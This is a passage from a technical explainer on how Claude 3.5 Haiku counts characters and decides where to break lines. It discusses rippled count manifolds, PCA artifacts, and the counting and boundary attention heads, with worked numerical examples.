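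The ringing also changes from layer to layer, as the derivation predicts. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of layers 0 to 3 and compared the similarities around counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. With each layer, the central peak got narrower and the outer rings got higher. The five-wave example changes the same way when the faster pair gains weight. If that pair has half the weight of the other waves, the similarity is 0.375 at 60° and 0 at 180°. With equal weight, both values are 0.2, so the peak is narrower and the far side has a positive ring.

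Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal, but only in a limited sense. The Fourier curve is the best k-dimensional approximation to a similarity matrix they chose, and the simulated curve is a stable arrangement under forces they also chose. Neither result follows from the loss Haiku was trained to reduce. Neither result predicts how many dimensions the count should occupy, so the figure of six is an observation about Haiku.

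The Fourier construction also differs from the real counts in two ways. First, it assumes that similarity depends only on the distance between two counts. In Haiku, similarity also depends on where the counts fall in the line, because the ranges of the features and probes widen along the line. Second, the construction puts the counts on a circle, so with 150 counts, 150 would be next to 1. In a line of text, those two counts are as far apart as possible.

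### Could PCA have produced the waves?

PCA can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this problem in neuroscience in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, and Shinn (2023) named it "phantom oscillations". If signals vary smoothly over time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, their principal components tend to look like Fourier modes. Plotting those components against each other gives shapes that seem meaningful.

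An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case that resembles Haiku's count features. Suppose many neurons have the same bell-shaped response z(t), and each has its own strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i. The response of neuron i is then approximately

y_i(t) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

One component follows the bell, and another follows its slope z′, which is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other, so it looks like a wave. Haiku's ten features are also hill-shaped responses at different positions, but they are much further apart than the small shifts in this example.

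Even random data can produce such curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when a point takes a long random walk in a space of very many dimensions, any two principal components of its path trace a Lissajous curve, the figure drawn by two coordinates that oscillate at different frequencies. In the limit, the jth component holds 6/(π²j²) of the variance, so the first six hold about 91%. Neither the 95% that Gurnee and colleagues found for Haiku's averages nor the close fit to Fourier components is therefore surprising in itself.

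The pattern of frequencies and variance across components can't settle whether oscillations are phantom or come from a real Fourier curve. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency and the slowest ones explain the most variance, according to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024). But a real Fourier curve also has most of its variance in the slow waves if similarity fades smoothly with distance.

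The ringing is better evidence because we can measure it without PCA. It appears in the cosine similarities of the average activations and in the decoder directions from dictionary learning. A random walk doesn't ring. If we measure its positions from their average, the dot product between two positions falls as they get further apart, and once it turns negative it stays negative. The return to positive similarity in Haiku therefore needs another explanation.

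Ordered quantities don't always give waves either. Bassi and Tomar found that the average activations for bracket depth and for the column of a table lie close to a straight line in all three of their models, with more than 90% of the variance in the first component.

Experiments that change the activations address the objection more directly. The ablation and patching tests on Haiku show that the model uses the count subspace when it breaks lines. Kitouni and colleagues ran a complementary test on networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei, in which the learned vectors for the number of neutrons form a helix. They set all but the first few principal components to zero, and the networks retained most of their accuracy. Stretching the helix lengthwise shifted the predictions by a constant amount. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along curves for concepts such as temperature and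 colour in language models, and the outputs changed smoothly and predictably.

These results make it very unlikely that the counting curve is an artifact. They are less informative about the ripples. The Haiku tests removed or replaced everything in the subspace, so they don't show how much worse the model would do if the curve were smoother, with only the slow waves.

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) helps to explain what PCA and the data each contribute to these shapes. The paper analyses how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 roll calls in 2005. It measures the distance d between two members by how often they disagreed, then converts it to 1 − exp(−d), which levels off for pairs who disagreed a lot. A method closely related to PCA then places the members on two horseshoes, one for each party.

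Diaconis and colleagues proved that such curves arise whenever items have an underlying order but only the distances between close neighbours are reliable. The order along a horseshoe is real, and in this case it roughly follows the members' political positions. The horseshoe bends because similarity levels off with distance. The researchers introduced that levelling-off when they converted the distances. In Haiku it is a property of the activations, and it affects what the model computes because attention heads take dot products between vectors.

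### Symmetry in the training text

The Fourier derivation assumes that the model should make nearby counts similar and distant counts unrelated, but it doesn't explain where this pattern comes from. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose that similar patterns among words come from how often words appear near each other in text.

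They start with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences alone. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j are their overall frequencies, then the embeddings capture the top eigenvectors of a matrix with entries of approximately

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

How often two months occur together in ordinary text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so March and May are related in much the same way as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It makes the matrix for the twelve months circulant, so its eigenvectors are again Fourier modes. The slowest pair of modes arranges the months in a circle, and the faster modes add ripples.

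They also solved the case of a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, for similarities that decay exponentially with distance, the same function that Diaconis and colleagues used. The components are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of a basic one, and sines and cosines alternate instead of sharing frequencies. Sliding a sine wave requires a cosine of the same frequency, so without these pairs no linear map could slide the curve exactly when only a few components are present. For a quantity with ends, like the character count, the sliding is presumably only approximate.

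The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a position from a wavy curve. The probe can approximate a straight line with a weighted sum of the waves, and each faster wave makes the approximation closer. This may be why a simple regression recovered Haiku's character count so well.

The predicted curves closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and they also match the internal representations of large language models. The curves are surprisingly robust, since the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics. The months' order can be recovered from their relations to other seasonal words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August".

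On this account, statistics in the text determine the shape, whereas Gurnee and colleagues emphasize the limited number of dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that both matter. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on twelve artificial features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, even though there were still too few dimensions for twelve separate directions. With twelve, each feature got its own direction.

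Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap between features can help when the features tend to occur together. In an autoencoder trained on Wikipedia text, "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, makes this kind of overlap more likely even when there is room to represent the features separately. Haiku's neighbouring count features are active together at most counts, so some of their overlap may be useful in the same way.

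The statistical account is harder to apply to the character count than to the months. We can measure how often the word "December" appears near other words, but no token stands for a count of 42, so the count has no such statistics of its own. Karkada and colleagues include Haiku's counting curve among the findings that motivate their theory, but they prove their results only for word embeddings.

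The missing step might come from the model's task. Within one document, the correct probability of a newline is usually almost the same 42 characters into a line as 43 characters in, but may be very different 100 characters in. Training could therefore make the activations for nearby counts similar, as the derivation requires. This extension of the theory is plausible, but the existing proofs don't cover it.

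## How attention heads build the count from token lengths

Haiku computes a fairly accurate character count within two layers. To do this, it has to add up the lengths of tokens at separate positions, but an attention head averages its inputs rather than summing them. Gurnee and colleagues call the mechanism that solves this problem the most complicated one they studied.

### Token lengths in the embedding

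A token's embedding is the vector the model looks up for it before the first layer runs. A token's length never changes, so training can store it in the embedding. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's embeddings over all tokens of each length, from one to fourteen characters, and applied PCA to the averages. The averages form a circle in the first two principal components and oscillate along the third. These three components account for 70% of the variance, and the shape is a small version of the rippled curve that the model later uses for the character count.

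The team also found dictionary features in layer 0 that respond to short, medium or long words. These ranges overlap, so some tokens activate both the medium and the long feature. Other tokens, including some common ones, activate none of them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the dictionary has a separate feature for each of these tokens, which encodes the token's length along with its other properties.

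An earlier blog post, *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, gives a simpler account, in which token length is a single direction in the embeddings and adding that direction takes the model from three characters to four or from four to five. The post fits a linear regression to the embeddings of a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, leaving out oddities such as a token made of 512 spaces, and recovers token length very cleanly. As with the character count, though, a good linear fit doesn't rule out a curved representation.

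One reader of the post tested whether the length direction matters for line-breaking in the smallest Pythia model. Removing it from the embeddings or adding more of it had little or no effect on the model's newline predictions. This is roughly what one would expect if token length lies on a circle with ripples, because removing one direction leaves the others in place. But another commenter replied that in a different model, changing the direction mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters. These were quick, informal experiments, and both commenters wondered whether there might be several length directions.

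Averages by length also reflect anything else that correlates with length. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) notes that short words are often frequent function words, while longer words are often rarer and carry more of the meaning. The study therefore matched the lengths of its examples before testing whether embeddings reveal which letters a token contains. For the same reason, some of the circle in Haiku's embeddings may reflect frequency or meaning.

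A token's length seems much easier to read from its embedding than its spelling is. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), a linear classifier couldn't extract a token's letters from its embedding, so the researchers used a nonlinear one.

### A toy head that adds lengths

A head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens since the newline would output their average length, which is about the same for short and long lines. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy head that avoids this problem by giving the leftover attention to the newline.

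In this construction, each token since the newline gets a fixed share of attention, α. After j tokens the newline has the remaining 1 − αj. When the head attends to the newline it writes nothing, and when it attends to any other token it writes a vector in a fixed direction u, with a length proportional to the number of characters in the token. For tokens with lengths ℓ₁ to ℓ_j, the output is

α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_j) · u

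This is α times the character count. With α = 1/16 and tokens of 4, 5, 6 and 3 characters, the head works as follows.

| Tokens since the newline | Length of the newest token | Attention on the newline | Output along u | Character count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 16/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 15/16 | 4/16 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 14/16 | 9/16 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 13/16 | 15/16 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 12/16 | 18/16 | 18 |

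After 16 tokens, the newline's share of attention is zero. A seventeenth token would require a share of −1/16, which is impossible. From then on, the head can at best divide its attention evenly among the tokens, so it computes an average again. If tokens average 4.5 characters, a line of 16 tokens (72 characters) and a line of 32 tokens (144 characters) both give an output of 4.5u. A smaller α would extend the range, but each character would then change the output by less, so noise would distort the count more.

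The toy head is also harder to build than it looks, because the newline's score must keep falling as the line gets longer. To give the correct attention shares, the newline's softmax weight must be 1/α − j times that of a single token, which is 15 times after one token, 12 times after four and equal after fifteen. If the scores were fixed so that the newline always had 12 times the weight of any other token, the output would be the character count divided by 12 + j. This output would keep growing, but going from 16 tokens to 32 would raise it by only 27%.

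Gurnee and colleagues mention two possible improvements. Several heads could start counting at different points in the line, which would cover longer lines. A head could also give each token attention in proportion to the token's length. The newline's share of attention would then shrink with every character, and that share would measure the character count.

Even a perfect toy head would separate 150 counts poorly, because all its outputs lie on one straight line, along the direction u.

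### What the real heads do

Like the toy head, the heads that build the count in Haiku (counting heads) use the previous newline as an attention sink, a token that attracts far more attention than its meaning would justify. In most language models, the sink is the first token of the text, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). A head must attend to something, so when it has little to contribute, it can attend to the sink.

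*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing views of what attention sinks are for. In one, a head attends to the sink to do nothing when no other token is useful to it. In the other, the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. The newline in Haiku's first layer doesn't quite fit either view. No earlier layer could have stored information there, yet the counting heads write something informative when they attend to it. If a head still puts all its attention on the newline, the current token must be near the start of the line.

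A real counting head attends only to the newline for the first s tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of r. The toy head, by contrast, shifts its attention away from the newline at a steady rate from the first token. Each real head has its own values of s and r, so the heads start to shift attention away from the newline at different points in the line. Most of them also attend somewhat more to longer tokens.

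The shift in attention tells the head roughly how many tokens have passed, but the model needs characters. For a line of n tokens with an average length of ā, the character count is nā. If μ is the average length of tokens in general, one can split this into two parts:

nā = nμ + n(ā − μ)

The first part is the number of tokens times a typical token length, and the second corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Gurnee and colleagues found that the counting heads approximately follow this scheme. While a head attends only to the newline, its output favours counts around sμ. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, at least s + r tokens must have passed, and its output favours counts around (s + r)μ. The head then adjusts for the lengths of the tokens it attends to.

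To measure the adjustment, the team computed

P_cᵀ W_OV E_t

for every count c and token length t. Here E_t is the average embedding of tokens with t characters, W_OV is the matrix that describes the head's OV circuit, and P_c is the weight vector of the logistic probe for count c. A high value means that attending to a token of length t pushes the residual stream towards count c. This is possible straight from the weights in layer 0, where the heads' inputs come directly from the embeddings. In all four heads that the team analysed in this way, the effect changes from "shorter than usual" to "longer than usual" at about four characters. That is close to the typical length of a token, since the median is 4 and the mean about 4.5.

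### One head, case by case

Gurnee and colleagues examine one head in detail, L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0). It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, including the newline itself, and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Its output is a vector that points towards the directions for some counts and away from those for others.

| Where L0H1 attends | Likely state of the line | Counts it favours | Counts it suppresses |
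|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newline | At most 3 tokens, about 15 characters | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Other tokens, of typical length | About 8 tokens of about 5 characters | Around 40 | – |
| Other tokens, shorter than 4 characters | The same number of tokens, but fewer characters | 10–35 | Above 40 |
| Other tokens, of 5 characters or more | The same number of tokens, but more characters | Above 40 | 10–35 |

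At the start of the line, the head doesn't need information about individual tokens. Three tokens rarely exceed 30 characters, so suppressing 30 to 80 is nearly always right. Token lengths matter more later in the line, where eight tokens make 24 characters if each has three, but 48 if each has six. In both cases L0H1 no longer attends to the newline and starts from an estimate of about 40, which the correction for token length lowers in the first case and raises in the second.

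When L0H1 splits its attention between the newline and other tokens, it writes a mixture of the two outputs, weighted by attention.

L0H1 gives only a rough estimate of the character count, and it can't distinguish between long lines. Both 12 and 30 tokens after the newline, it attends only to the last few tokens and not to the newline. If those tokens are of typical length, its output favours 40 characters in both cases, although the true counts would be about 54 and 135. Other heads have to cover the rest of the line. The team compares each layer 0 head's role to classification, because each head mainly separates one stretch of the line from another.

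### Why it takes several heads

When Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each layer 0 head along the first three principal components of the character-count probes, each head's outputs lay almost on a straight ray, but their sum across heads formed a curve.

The rays are straight because of the averaging. Let a be the share of attention on the newline. Then the head's output is

a · o_newline + (1 − a) · o_tokens

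where o_newline is what the head writes when it attends to the newline and o_tokens is its average output for the other tokens it attends to. In a single line, o_tokens depends on the words. But averaged over many texts, the tokens around the 40th character are much like those around the 100th, so o_tokens stays nearly the same. As the line gets longer, a falls from one to zero, and the average output moves along a straight line from o_newline to o_tokens.

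Attention heads whose outputs each move in a straight line can add up to a curve. Suppose one head gradually shifts its attention away from the newline between 0 and 40 characters, and a second does so between 40 and 80. Up to 40 characters, the sum of their outputs moves in the first head's direction. After that, the first head's output stops changing and the sum moves in the second head's direction, so the path has a corner at 40. If the second head starts to shift before the first has finished, the corner becomes a bend. More heads with different starting points add more bends, each in a new direction.

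One head couldn't build the count alone for the same reason. A head's output can only contain curvature that is already in its inputs. The embeddings contain some, since token lengths lie on a circle, but that circle represents only the length of each token, not how far along the line it is.

Layer 1 heads respond to token lengths, much as layer 0 heads do, but they can also use the rough character counts that layer 0 has just written. Those inputs already form a curve, so a single layer 1 head can output a curve. Together, the layer 1 heads produce a more complex curve than layer 0 does, and the estimate gets sharper. Gurnee and colleagues don't work through any layer 1 head in as much detail as L0H1. One plausible reason the second pass helps is that each token in the line has its own rough estimate with its own errors, and combining several estimates would cancel part of the noise.

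### How much of the count the heads explain

To check how well the heads account for the count, the team added up the heads' outputs at each token, compared the sum with the 150 probe vectors and took the best match as the prediction. Predictions from five layer 0 heads had an R² of 0.93. One of the five attends to the previous token, and the team describes the attention patterns of the other four. Predictions from eleven heads in the first two layers had an R² of 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these figures would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters.

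Layer 0 alone reaches an R² of 0.93, but counting tokens would do about as well. Suppose that token lengths vary independently around a mean of 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, which is a guess but probably not far off. The length of a line of n tokens then differs from 4.5n characters by about 2.5√n, or 10 characters for a line of 16 tokens. Over character counts from 1 to 150, a predictor given only the exact number of tokens would reach an R² of about 0.94. So the layer 0 result doesn't show that the corrections for token length help, and the evidence for them comes from the OV circuits. The result for eleven heads does exceed what token counting could achieve under these assumptions.

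The analysis leaves out the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) in these layers because attention affects the character count about four times as much. This is a reasonable simplification for a first account, but MLPs are nonlinear, so unlike a single attention head, they can turn a straight line into a curve. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their argument that curvature requires several heads to cases where MLPs don't contribute. Some of the curvature in Haiku may come from MLPs, even if attention produces most of it.

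Most of this evidence is descriptive, covering where the heads attend, what their weights would write and how well the sum matches the true count. The study has less evidence about what happens when the counting heads go wrong, though some inserted characters that draw attention away from the newline also disrupt Haiku's line breaks.

The two-layer account may also be specific to Haiku. In T-Tech's replication, linear probes read the count best after the first two layers in all seven open-weight models tested. The best layer ranged from layer 3 in a small Pythia model to layer 18 in one version of Gemma 3. Those models might still build a rough count early and refine it over later layers, as Haiku seems to do over fewer layers.

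### Computing the line width

The model also needs the length of the lines it has already finished. Haiku stores this at the newline tokens, where a separate family of features responds to the number of characters between one newline and the next. Like the character-count features, each covers a range of widths, and together they cover all widths. Gurnee and colleagues hadn't expected to find the width only at newlines.

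Haiku seems to measure finished and unfinished lines in much the same way, with many heads each contributing part of the answer. But the two sets of heads only partly overlap, probably because of the attention sink. At an ordinary token, a counting head can find the start of the line by attending to the most recent newline. At a newline, the most recent newline is the current token, so a head that attended to it would behave as if the line had just begun. To measure the line that just ended, the head has to attend to the newline before that.

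This gives the length of each line, which is usually a little less than the line width. Gurnee and colleagues don't establish how Haiku combines the lengths of several lines into one estimate, but they suggest two possibilities. The model might use the length of the longest line so far, or a moving average of the last several line lengths that gives recent lines more weight.

The first four lines of the Gettysburg example have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters, so the longest line exactly matches the width of 40. A moving average that gives half its weight to the newest line goes from 34 to 37, 38 and 37.5, which is too low. A model could learn to correct for this, since wrapped lines tend to fall short of the limit by a fairly predictable amount. Neither the maximum nor the moving average uses the upper bounds that the text also sets on the width.

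The two rules would behave differently in a document that switches from wide lines to narrow ones, such as an email that quotes an older message. A model that used the longest line would keep predicting wide lines after the switch, while one that used a moving average would adapt within a few lines. A single overlong line near the start of a document would permanently raise the longest-line estimate, but its effect on the moving average would fade.

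## How the model compares the count with the line width

To break a line in the right place, Haiku has to compute how many characters are left on it, but it represents the character count and the line width at different positions in the text. In the aluminum prompt, the count of 42 is at "called", while the lengths of the finished lines, 49 and 47, are at two earlier newlines.

An attention head's OV circuit could copy the line width to the current token and leave the subtraction to later layers, or its QK circuit could compare the character count with the width directly. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that make the comparison in the QK circuit, which they call boundary heads. The query carries the current character count, the newline's key carries the line width, and the head attends to the newline when the two nearly match.

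### How the boundary heads came to light

The first clue was an attribution graph with several edges from features at the previous newline to features that predict a newline. To learn why attention heads attended to that previous newline, the team used Kamath and colleagues' method, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

The method first writes the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features. Let the features at the current token have activities f_a and directions d_a, and let those at the newline have activities g_b and directions e_b. Leaving aside bias and reconstruction error, the score is then

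score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (W_Q d_a) · (W_K e_b)

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so the largest terms show which pairs contribute most to the score. Here the top feature on the newline's side responded to a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the top feature on the current token's side responded to a character count of 35 to 50. The aluminum prompt's values are within these ranges: its previous line has 47 characters, and its count is 42.

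Each of these features covers only part of a curve, so the team then examined how the head's weights transform the two curves as a whole.

### What the head's weights do to the two curves

The team trained a second set of 150 logistic probes to predict the line width. They multiplied the count probes by the head's query matrix W_Q and the width probes by its key matrix W_K, then computed the cosine similarity of every count with every width. They repeated the comparison without the head's weights, and again with the weights of a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

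| Where the comparison takes place | Width that best matches count i | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | k = i | About 0.25 |
| Boundary head's query–key space | k slightly larger than i | Close to 1 |
| Random head's query–key space | Almost no pattern | – |

A cosine similarity of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 75°, so vectors on the two curves point in mostly different directions in the residual stream, even though they are most similar when the count equals the width. A layer that reads the count therefore picks up little of the width, and vice versa.

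The boundary head's weights bring both curves into a shared space where they nearly coincide, and slide one along the other so that count i lines up with width i + ε, where ε is a small offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this sliding a twist. Because of the offset, the head responds shortly before the line is full, while the model can still act on the response.

The high cosine similarities form a narrow band next to the diagonal, so each count matches only a small range of widths. A similarity close to 1 would mean little without this pattern, because a head that projected every vector onto a single direction would give every pair a similarity of 1 or −1. The random head is a useful control because it shows that typical query and key weights don't produce such a band from the same probes.

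Bassi and Tomar use "twist" differently. In their study of other ordered quantities, they gave attention heads a twist score, which measures how much a head's query weights change the distances between points on one curve. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that only slid a circular curve along itself would score zero.

A head's offset could also compensate for how far finished lines fall short of the limit on average, but not for an unusually short line. The first line of the Gettysburg example has 34 characters, while the limit is 40. A head with an offset of five that used only this line would respond most strongly at 29 characters, eleven before the limit. Spreading attention over several newlines might reduce such errors.

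Gurnee and colleagues point out that the same comparison mechanism would work for any separator, such as the double newline between lines in some documents or the vertical bar between table cells. This is because the QK circuit handles the distance, while the OV circuit can independently copy the type of separator. A boundary head could therefore indicate both that a break is near and which separator to expect.

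### A worked example on a circle

A circle is the simplest curve on which this comparison works. Place the counts on a circle of radius one at 2.4° per character, so that 150 characters make a full turn, and place the widths on the same circle. The key for width k is

(cos 2.4°k, sin 2.4°k)

Now let the head turn each query forward by five characters, or 12°. The query for count i is

(cos 2.4°(i + 5), sin 2.4°(i + 5))

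The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so

score = cos(2.4° × (i + 5 − k)) = cos(2.4° × (5 − r))

where r = k − i is the number of characters remaining. The count and the width have dropped out except for their difference. For a width of 50 the score peaks at a count of 45, and for a width of 120 it peaks at 115. One head with one fixed set of weights therefore works for every width, including widths that were rare in training, as long as both curves cover them.

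The circle produces a score with too broad a peak. At a width of 50, the score is 1 when five characters remain and 0.98 when the line is full. It is still 0.5 at a count of 20, when 30 characters remain.

Faster waves help, as they do in the Fourier curve. Suppose the curve has three pairs of coordinates with equal weight, which cycle once, twice and three times around the circle. It then occupies six dimensions, as Haiku's counting curve does. The head has to turn the three pairs by 12°, 24° and 36°, and with θ = 2.4° × (5 − r) the score becomes

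score = (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ) / 3

| Count, at width 50 | Characters remaining | Plain circle | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 45 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Five characters from the peak, the score has fallen by 2% for the plain circle and by 10% for the three-pair curve, so the ripples also make the comparison with the line width more precise.

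A head can also match token positions by combining a rotation with a sharp peak. *Round and Round We Go!* (2024) describes a head that attends to the previous token in models with rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Before this rotation, all the keys are identical, and each query is a copy of the key turned by one step, so it ends up exactly aligned with the key one position back. The construction uses one of the fastest rotations available, so the other keys are well out of line and get less attention. Rotary encodings measure distance in tokens, but a boundary head has to measure it in characters.

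The 2.4° step is illustrative, but it is close to the step T-Tech measured in three open-weight models. In the plane of the first two principal components, the average activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B make a full turn about every 155 characters, or 2.3° per character. All the text in that experiment was 150 characters wide, so the length of the turn may partly reflect that width.

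On a closed circle, the head would also respond to a line that had just begun as if it were nearly full. With a width of 150 and a count of 2, the query and key are 343° apart, which is the same as 17°, so the score is 0.96. A real counting curve has two ends that need not meet, so a model can avoid this problem.

### From scores to attention

The softmax turns these scores into attention. If the newline has score s, and the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores add up to B, the newline's share of attention is

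e^s / (e^s + B)

The share thus depends on both the other tokens and the match between count and width. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains individual scores but not the competition between positions.

The exponential sharpens the peak further. Suppose that B stays fixed and a perfect match scores S. S has to be about 32 on the plain circle, but only about 7 on the three-pair curve, for the odds of attending to the newline to halve within five characters of the peak. A model could reach the higher score on the plain circle by making its queries and keys very long.

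Ringing makes a boundary head partly match counts that are far from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues saw these false matches in the dot products and concluded that the softmax makes the model robust to them. If the peak score were 10 and the score on a secondary ring were 2, the odds of attending to the newline would be about 3,000 (e⁸) times lower on the ring than at the peak.

### Why one number on each side would fail

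If an attention head had only a single number for the count and a single number for the width, it could only multiply them. The score would then be the count times the width. With a width of 50, the score five characters before the end is 45 × 50 = 2,250. With a width of 150, the line reaches that score after only 15 characters. With a width of 40, it reaches it only after about 56 characters, 16 past the limit.

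No threshold works for all three widths. The weights can rescale the numbers and biases can shift them, but the product (i + c)(k + d) still rises or falls steadily with the count and has no special value where the count approaches the width. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for storing the counts in several dimensions. Two dimensions are enough for a rotation, and the extra dimensions allow more curvature.

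The argument rules out a single number on each side, but not every straight-line code. Suppose the query has a second entry that is always 1, and the newline's key has the entries 1 and −k, while all other keys are zero. Then

(i, 1) · (1, −k) = i − k

This is the difference the model needs, with the sign reversed. After the softmax, the head would attend increasingly to the newline as the line of text filled up, whatever the line width. A straight line that misses the origin can therefore support the comparison.

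The second reason that Gurnee and colleagues give is that this code has poor resolution. As the characters remaining go from 149 to 0, the head's score crosses its range in 149 equal steps, so one character changes the score by less than 1% of the range. The three-pair curve changes by about 5% of its range per character where it is steepest. To match that, the straight-line code would need a much wider range of scores, and therefore much longer vectors. It uses most of its range for distinctions that don't matter for the decision, such as between 100 and 101 characters remaining.

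### Why it takes several heads

The three-pair curve is flat at its peak and steepest about 15 characters away from it. A boundary head therefore gives the least precise information at the distance where it responds most strongly. It also responds nearly the same at equal distances on either side of the peak.

Haiku's heads have this problem too. The output of the one that the study labels head 0 has a roughly symmetrical peak near 11 characters remaining, so it should be similar at 5 and 17. If the model relied on this head alone, it couldn't tell those two cases apart. That would be a serious problem for line-breaking, since " aluminum" fits in 17 characters but not in 5.

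Using several heads with different offsets solves this problem. To measure what each head contributes, the team trained probes for every value of characters remaining below 40. They then recorded how strongly each head attended to the newline at each distance, and the size of its output within the space of these probes. The heads' responses peaked at different distances and overlapped, as expected from the analysis of the weights. This check matters because the cosine similarities involve only probes and weights, while these measurements come from the model running on text.

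For three heads in one layer, Gurnee and colleagues give the range in which each head's output varies most. Together, these ranges cover the last 20 characters of the line.

| Characters remaining | Heads whose output varies most |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Head 0 |
| 5–10 | Heads 0 and 2 |
| 10–15 | Heads 1 and 2 |
| 15–20 | Heads 0 and 1 |

Heads 1 and 2 can both help to separate 5 characters remaining from 17, because head 1's output changes mainly between 10 and 20 and head 2's changes mainly between 5 and 15. Head 0 can then provide detail at both ends of the range, where the other two would resolve its ambiguity.

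As with the counting heads, each boundary head's average output moves along an almost straight line, and a curve appears only when the outputs of several heads are added together. The first two principal components of the characters-remaining space capture 92% of the variance. In this plane, the points on the summed curve are evenly spaced, so each character moves the vector by about the same amount and no part of the range is much harder to read than the rest.

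Two dimensions are enough here because the model has to be precise only near the end of the line. Few words are longer than 20 characters, so whether 60 or 70 characters remain rarely affects the next token.

The offsets don't all go in the same direction. In another comparison of three boundary heads, one aligned equal counts and widths, one matched each count with a larger width, and one matched each count with a smaller width. The third head would score highest on a line that had already run past its limit. It could still be useful on a normal line because its score would be rising over the last few characters, where the score of a head that peaks exactly at the limit is nearly flat.

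Haiku has such sets of heads in several layers, usually with about three heads per set and similar offsets. Gurnee and colleagues compare the arrangement to stereoscopic vision, while noting that "stereo" isn't accurate for three heads. A single head couldn't produce the curvature in the output, so after finding the first boundary head they predicted that there were others, and then found them. This successful prediction is better evidence for the geometric account than a description fitted afterwards. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a Llama model, where three heads have overlapping ranges.

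### Removing and replacing the characters remaining

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this two-dimensional subspace by repeating the two experiments they had run on the character count. Removing the subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline.

This result alone could mean that the subspace only signals that the end of the line is near, without representing the exact distance. The patching experiment gives more specific evidence. At "called" in the aluminum prompt, where 8 characters actually remain, the team replaced the average activation for 8 with the average for other values and recorded how Haiku's prediction of the newline changed.

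The word " aluminum" takes nine characters including its space, but a full stop follows it, and a wrapping program keeps the two on the same line, so they need ten. A model that followed this rule exactly would predict a newline when nine or fewer characters remained on the line, and the word when ten or more remained. At nine, the right answer depends on the full stop, which the model also has to predict, so it would be reasonable for the prediction to change gradually around this point.

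Replacing the estimate changed the newline prediction, and the team had to patch only the last token, rather than the last two as for the character count. The difference makes sense because boundary heads write the number of characters remaining directly at the token where the model predicts whether a newline comes next.

Like the count patch, this experiment used a single prompt. It also tested the subspace the boundary heads write to rather than the heads themselves. The evidence that the heads compute the distance by sliding one curve along another comes from their weights and attention patterns. A direct test would be to change a head's offset by a few characters and check whether Haiku breaks its lines earlier or later by the same amount.

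### The resemblance to boundary cells

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate a family of dictionary features that respond to how close the line is to its limit. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to boundary cells, neurons that are active when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall or other edge of its surroundings. Both the features and the cells vary in the distance at which they respond most strongly and in how wide a range of distances they cover.

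The likeness is limited, and the study offers it only as a parallel. An animal can see or touch a wall, but nothing in the current line marks where the line must end. Haiku infers the boundary from the lengths of earlier lines, so its boundary features can misplace the edge even when the character count is exact.

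## How the model decides whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads give Haiku an estimate of the characters remaining on the line. To choose the next token, Haiku also needs the length of the word it is about to write. With eight characters remaining, " tin" fits on the current line, but " aluminum" has to go on the next one.

### Using a word before writing it

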